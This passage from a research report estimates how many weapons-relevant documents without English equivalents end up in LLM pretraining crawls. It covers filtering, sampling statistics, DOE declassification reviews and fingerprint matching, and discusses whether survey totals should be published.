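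*Apertus* also filtered heavily. For 20 of the largest languages in FineWeb-2, including Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Persian, it used only the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality score. For Persian, that means between 5 and 17 million of the 51 million documents. For smaller languages it sampled at random, so an obscure technical page was as likely to be included as any other.

A filter that selects for simple teaching material may remove some weapons-relevant documents by accident, in any language, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist still flagged plenty of web text that had already passed a quality filter, though much of it was harmless. Other developers select for difficult material, so the same paper can be missing from one corpus and present in another built from the same crawl.

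### Text that developers get elsewhere

Developers also get text from sources other than public crawls. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Large developers also run their own crawlers, and most do not publish what they collect. These crawlers may visit more pages per site, accept larger files or start from different countries. A Chinese company crawling from inside China would avoid most of the connection problems that Brussee measured, since more than nine in ten government sites opened from Shanghai.

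Some governments and public institutions have built corpora for models in their own languages. Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads the LLM-jp project, whose corpus includes PDFs and web pages from the National Diet Library's archive of public-sector websites, along with descriptions of publicly funded research. The National Library of Norway has supplied digitised books and newspapers for Norwegian models. Such corpora can include material that Common Crawl missed or cut short, and they tend to favour official and scholarly text.

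Licensed databases could make a larger difference, particularly for Chinese. In 2024 the publishers Taylor & Francis and Wiley disclosed that they had sold AI companies access to their content, which is mostly in English. In 2023 CNKI's operating company and Huawei announced a language model for academic work. A model trained on CNKI's full texts could learn from tens of millions of articles and theses that no public crawler can open. There is no public evidence that a Western developer has a similar licence, and China's recent concern about foreigners collecting its data makes one less likely.

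Digitised books are another route. According to US court records, Anthropic downloaded pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over the pirated copies. Harvard's library has released almost a million out-of-copyright volumes in more than 250 languages. Because copyright lasts so long, such collections consist mainly of old books and contain little about modern laboratory practice.

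Open collections outside the crawl still have limited coverage of the languages that matter most here. Common Corpus, one of the largest, has mainly English and French text, with significant amounts in German, Spanish and Italian, according to Mozilla's *Announcing Common Corpus*. Its developers planned to add more than 12 million openly licensed scientific publications. Russian-only datasets make up 0.5% of the volume of all datasets shared on Hugging Face, and Chinese-only datasets make up 1.0%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Both shares are far below the languages' shares of web pages, though another 35% of the volume is in multilingual datasets, which may contain a lot of Russian or Chinese text.

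Common Crawl's holdings are an unreliable guide to any particular developer's corpus. The developer may have discarded most of the crawl, or may have whole databases that the crawl lacks. Outside researchers can search the public crawl and count what is there, but they can't do this for a private collection.

A licensed database has one advantage over a crawl for removing hazardous text. CNKI sells its theses in series by subject, so a developer could decline to buy a series, or have a specialist who reads Chinese screen it before adding any of it to the corpus. Crawled text is unsorted, so the developer has to find the relevant documents among billions of pages.

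## Estimating what is both unduplicated and crawled

Nobody has counted the weapons-relevant documents that have no English equivalent and are also in a web-scale crawl. A rough calculation can still show how uncertain the number is, and which missing measurement would help most. For one language, the expected number is

E = N × p × u × c × s,

where

- N is the number of documents in the language,
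- p is the base rate, the share of them that is weapons-relevant,
- u is the share of those that has no English equivalent,
- c is the share of those whose full text a crawl captures, and
- s is the share of those that survives text cleaning, which includes extraction, language labelling and quality selection.

This is the earlier product N × r × u × c, with r renamed p. It has one more factor because a crawled file can still be dropped before training.

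### An invented example

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (N) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Base rate (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weapons-relevant documents | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with no English equivalent (u) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of those crawled (c) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of those surviving cleaning (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
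| Expected number (E) | 0.1 | 15 | 900 |

In the low case, the corpus has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing even one such document. The high estimate is 9,000 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 100 between the two cases.

E depends most on the base rate, p. Changing only p from the middle case gives an E of 1.5 to 150, compared with 3 to 45 for c and 5 to 30 for u. Perfect cleaning would at most double the middle estimate, but a developer who also kept only the top tenth of documents by quality score might reduce it to 1.5.

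Developers partly determine c. A developer who licensed the full text of the whole literature would have a c close to 1, which would raise the middle estimate from 15 to 150. Omitting u gives an estimate of what an English-only hazard filter leaves behind, including translations, and raises the middle estimate from 15 to 50.

### Why borrowed shares can mislead

The formula is exact only if researchers measure each share among the documents that passed the previous step. Suppose that a crawl captures 100 of the 1,000 relevant documents in the middle case, so c appears to be 0.1. Authors who publish an English version may be more likely to post their work free online, so perhaps 94 of the 100 have an English equivalent. The crawl then contains only 6 of the 300 documents without an English equivalent, so the correct value of c is 0.02, and E is 3 instead of 15.

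There is some evidence that documents with and without English equivalents differ in other ways. Times Higher Education reported that, in the conservation studies Amano and colleagues screened, the evidence in English was not a "random subset" of the evidence in all languages.

Values from science in general may also be wrong for sensitive work, which may be both less translated and less open. In that case, u would be higher than the general figure and c lower, and the two errors could cancel out. With u at 0.6 and c at 0.05, E is still 15, but 600 relevant documents would lack an English equivalent instead of 300. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer who licensed the literature instead of crawling it. For Soviet science, u may be lower than the general figure, since government translators favoured work of military interest.

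### What existing counts suggest about the base rate

Several teams have counted dual-use papers in English, and their results depend heavily on the definition. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) began with 20,099 biomedical papers with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. More than 73% were about mutations in mostly human genes, such as those involved in cancer, and did not mention a microbe. Only 145 papers appeared dangerous by the criteria in US policy, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. Of the experiments, 15 met the criteria, or about 1 in 1,300 of the original papers.

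The phrase was also a poor way to find the relevant work. Godbold and colleagues knew of 62 papers in which a gene from one microbe had made another more harmful, and only 12 of those papers used the phrase.

Experts disagree about individual papers too. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of the same study, three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on the other seven. The dangerous share of this small set is 41% if all three must agree and 73% if one vote is enough.

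CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a broader definition covering experiments that remove a function as well as those that add one, and found far more papers, about 7,000 from 2000 to mid-2022.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. A word filter kept 4.5% of them. A language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of those and flagged 11.4% on dual-use criteria. If that rate held for every paper that passed the filter, about 1 in 200 of all the preprints would be flagged, 50 times the base rate in the middle case above.

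This figure is too uncertain to use as a base rate. No specialists checked the scores on a large scale, and a second language model gave the papers an average score about a sixth of the first model's. When the first model scored the same papers three times, its scores varied most on some of the criteria about practical detail, which are closest to what makes a document weapons-relevant.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
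|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged | 8.42% |
| Godbold and colleagues | "Gain of function" papers that appeared dangerous | 0.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Preprints flagged on dual-use criteria (extrapolated) | About 0.5% |
| Godbold and colleagues | "Gain of function" papers with experiments that met the criteria | 0.07% |

The 8.42% figure is the least suitable of these. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard, and they think the filter wrongly flagged many documents. Even the two-stage version, which removed fewer documents, deleted an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short. It also removed some English-to-French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had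 learned only from English text. An English-trained classifier could therefore overstate the base rate in another language, as well as understate it.

### Why random sampling struggles

Specialists could measure p by reading a random sample, but if only 1 in 10,000 documents is relevant, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no relevant documents.

Finding nothing would reveal little. If the true rate is p, the chance of no finds among n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

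p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For large n it is close to 3/n, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of 3 (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). For 3,000 documents the limit is 0.1%, or 10,000 documents in a literature of 10 million. That is the number in the high case, so finding none in the sample would be only weak evidence against that case and could not distinguish between the other two cases.

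The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of qualifying documents found. An error of about 20% therefore requires finding 25. If 1 in 10,000 documents qualifies, specialists would have to read about 250,000, which at ten minutes each is more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Amano and colleagues could screen 419,679 papers by hand partly because relevant studies were much more common in their field. They found 1,234, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000 they would have found about 42.

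Rare documents also tend to cluster. In 1999 the US Department of Energy began searching declassified records at the National Archives for nuclear weapons information that other agencies had released by mistake. Its reviewers had covered 204 million pages by 2006 and found 2,766 such documents, according to Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*. That is one document in every 74,000 pages, but the rate varied enormously:

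- In one batch of about 100 million pages, the Department of Energy found 840 classified pages, or 1 in 119,000.
- In a batch of 465,000 pages, it found 736, or 1 in about 630.
- In a batch of 2.5 million pages, it found nine, as reported in RCFP's *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*, from an American press-freedom group.

The highest of these rates is about 440 times the lowest. Classified pages are not necessarily useful to a weapon-maker, and the reviewers did not choose the batches at random. But if theses cluster by department in the same way, an estimate based on a few universities could be badly wrong. Surveyors could sample more heavily where they expect finds and adjust for this afterwards, though they would first have to work out where to look.

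#### Sorting the documents by machine first

Language models could do most of the reading. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.96 to 0.98 for the best model it tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant documents the model identifies and the share of irrelevant ones it correctly rejects.

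Suppose a model gets 98% on both. In the middle case it would flag 980 of the 1,000 relevant documents, along with about 200,000 irrelevant ones, or about 200 for each relevant one. Specialists would still have only a fiftieth as much to read as before.

Finding out what the model missed is harder. It would have rejected about 9.8 million documents, and specialists could read only a sample of those. If they read 30,000 and found nothing relevant, the rate of relevant documents could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 by the rule of 3. That would mean 980 missed documents, as many as the model had caught. A language in which the model performs worse than expected could therefore seem to have a low base rate.

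### A careful survey would produce a dangerous list

To measure E directly, researchers would have to identify documents on the open web that would help a weapon-maker and have no English equivalent. Their records would amount to a list of these documents, probably with web addresses. More expert researchers would produce a more dangerous list because they would remove more of the false leads.

US officials treat expert confirmation as a hazard in itself. *Management of Restricted Data*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars people with access to classified nuclear information from confirming that anything in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. The stated reason is that a comment can confirm where the information is, that it is secret and that it is correct. The rule covers only nuclear information, but the reasoning applies equally to a biologist who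 grades theses.

Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset so that others could check their results, as scientists normally do. It covers only titles and abstracts that were already public, so the added risk is probably modest, but a similar release from a survey of full texts would be a guide to the most useful texts. O'Brien and colleagues were more cautious, withholding the documents that their filter had removed and redacting the criteria they had given a language model for recognising such text. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the removed text was harmless, except in a few printed samples.

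### Safer ways to measure

Researchers can measure u, c and s without handling hazardous documents by studying harmless topics, as benchmark builders do when they test proxy knowledge. One possible model, from the work on automated screening, is a search for papers with data on the density of silicate glass, which are hard to find with ordinary searches. A team could collect Chinese papers and theses with such data, look for English equivalents, and check which full texts are in a crawl and survive cleaning. It could then publish everything, including the titles.

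The samples need not be large. If the true value of c is 0.1, a random sample of 400 documents with no English equivalent would usually estimate it to within three percentage points. With u at 0.3, finding those 400 would require checking about 1,300 documents for equivalents. If such studies settled u, c and s at their middle values, the range for E would shrink from a factor of 9,000 to a factor of 100, and the remaining range would be due entirely to p.

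A value of c borrowed from glass research may not fit weapons-relevant work, because glass research may be more open. Researchers could also measure c for topics that companies or governments treat as sensitive for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as industrial processes with commercial value. If c varied little between these and ordinary topics, borrowing the value would be more reasonable.

Only the base rate requires judging hazardous text. Specialists with security clearance could do this on computers with no outside connection and release only counts. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) shows roughly how this works. Reviewers examined 4,031,160 pages and found 515 documents containing classified nuclear information. The department published the totals, put the details in a classified appendix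 and withdrew the documents from public access.

A private company can take part in such an arrangement. Staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment before the company built its nuclear classifier. Because each side had information it could not share, they tested the classifier on invented conversations. A survey team could also train its graders on invented documents, but Anthropic's experience with filtering suggests that these may differ too much from real ones to measure accuracy.

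The main practical difficulty would be staffing, since few people have a security clearance, specialist knowledge and fluent Persian. Outsiders would also have to trust the count. A second cleared team could grade some of the same documents without seeing the first team's answers, and the two teams could publish how often they agreed.

#### Matching fingerprints

Researchers have already measured rare and illegal material in a training set without viewing it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. According to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints with child-protection organisations' databases, and a Canadian organisation confirmed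 matches where possible. The team also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations then verified, according to Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

Fingerprint matching can find extremely rare items. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the dataset, removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists before releasing a cleaned version. The original index had some 5.8 billion images, so it removed about 1 in 2.6 million.

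For text, a government body could in principle hold a confidential list of weapons-relevant documents and use fingerprints of them to count how many are in a developer's corpus. This would measure c and s for those documents, but not p, because the list would omit any document the body had not already found. A translation or new scan of a listed document might not match its fingerprint. The fingerprints would need protection, since anyone who had them could test whether a particular document was on the list.

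### Should even the totals be public?

The strongest reason to publish totals is that people can act on them. Fortune (2023) reported that, on the eve of the Stanford report's release, LAION announced it had temporarily taken down its datasets to check them. A developer deciding whether to build hazard filters in Chinese would similarly want to know whether E is closer to 0.1 or to 900.

Outsiders can also use totals to question the cost of secrecy. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group, obtained cost data for the Department of Energy's search and used the number of documents found to calculate that the search had cost almost $8,000 per document. In remarks quoted by Aftergood, Burr doubted whether adversaries would have found the "needle in the archival haystack", and argued that many of the withdrawn documents had little or no sensitivity.

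However, a total is hard to interpret if the criteria are secret. The US patent office publishes the number of secrecy orders on inventions. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* records 6,471 orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 356 new ones imposed that year, up from 125 the year before. The figures don't show whether inventors were producing more dangerous work or officials had become more cautious. FAS noted about earlier figures that the criteria were unpublished, so the real scope of the secrecy was not publicly known.

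Totals can also help someone who is looking for hazardous documents. A high total would give them reason to search, and a breakdown by language, document type and collection would narrow the search. The Department of Energy could publish its totals fairly safely because it had already withdrawn the documents. Publishing totals from a survey of the open web would be riskier, because no single body can withdraw a thesis stored on servers in several countries.

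Finally, a published total could lead officials to restrict access to too much material. RCFP reported that the Department of Energy withdrew seven reels of microfilm, with 2,100 harmless pages, to secure the nine pages it had found among 2.5 million. A university that learned it held three hazardous theses, but not which ones, might take its whole collection offline.

The best compromise is probably to publish a total for each large language, rounded to the nearest power of ten, with a general description of the criteria and the rate of agreement between graders. This would be precise enough for a developer choosing where to spend money on filtering, since the plausible values differ by factors of thousands, but it would give a searcher little help. The breakdown by collection is more dangerous, so the survey team could instead share it in confidence with the developers and librarians who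 need it.
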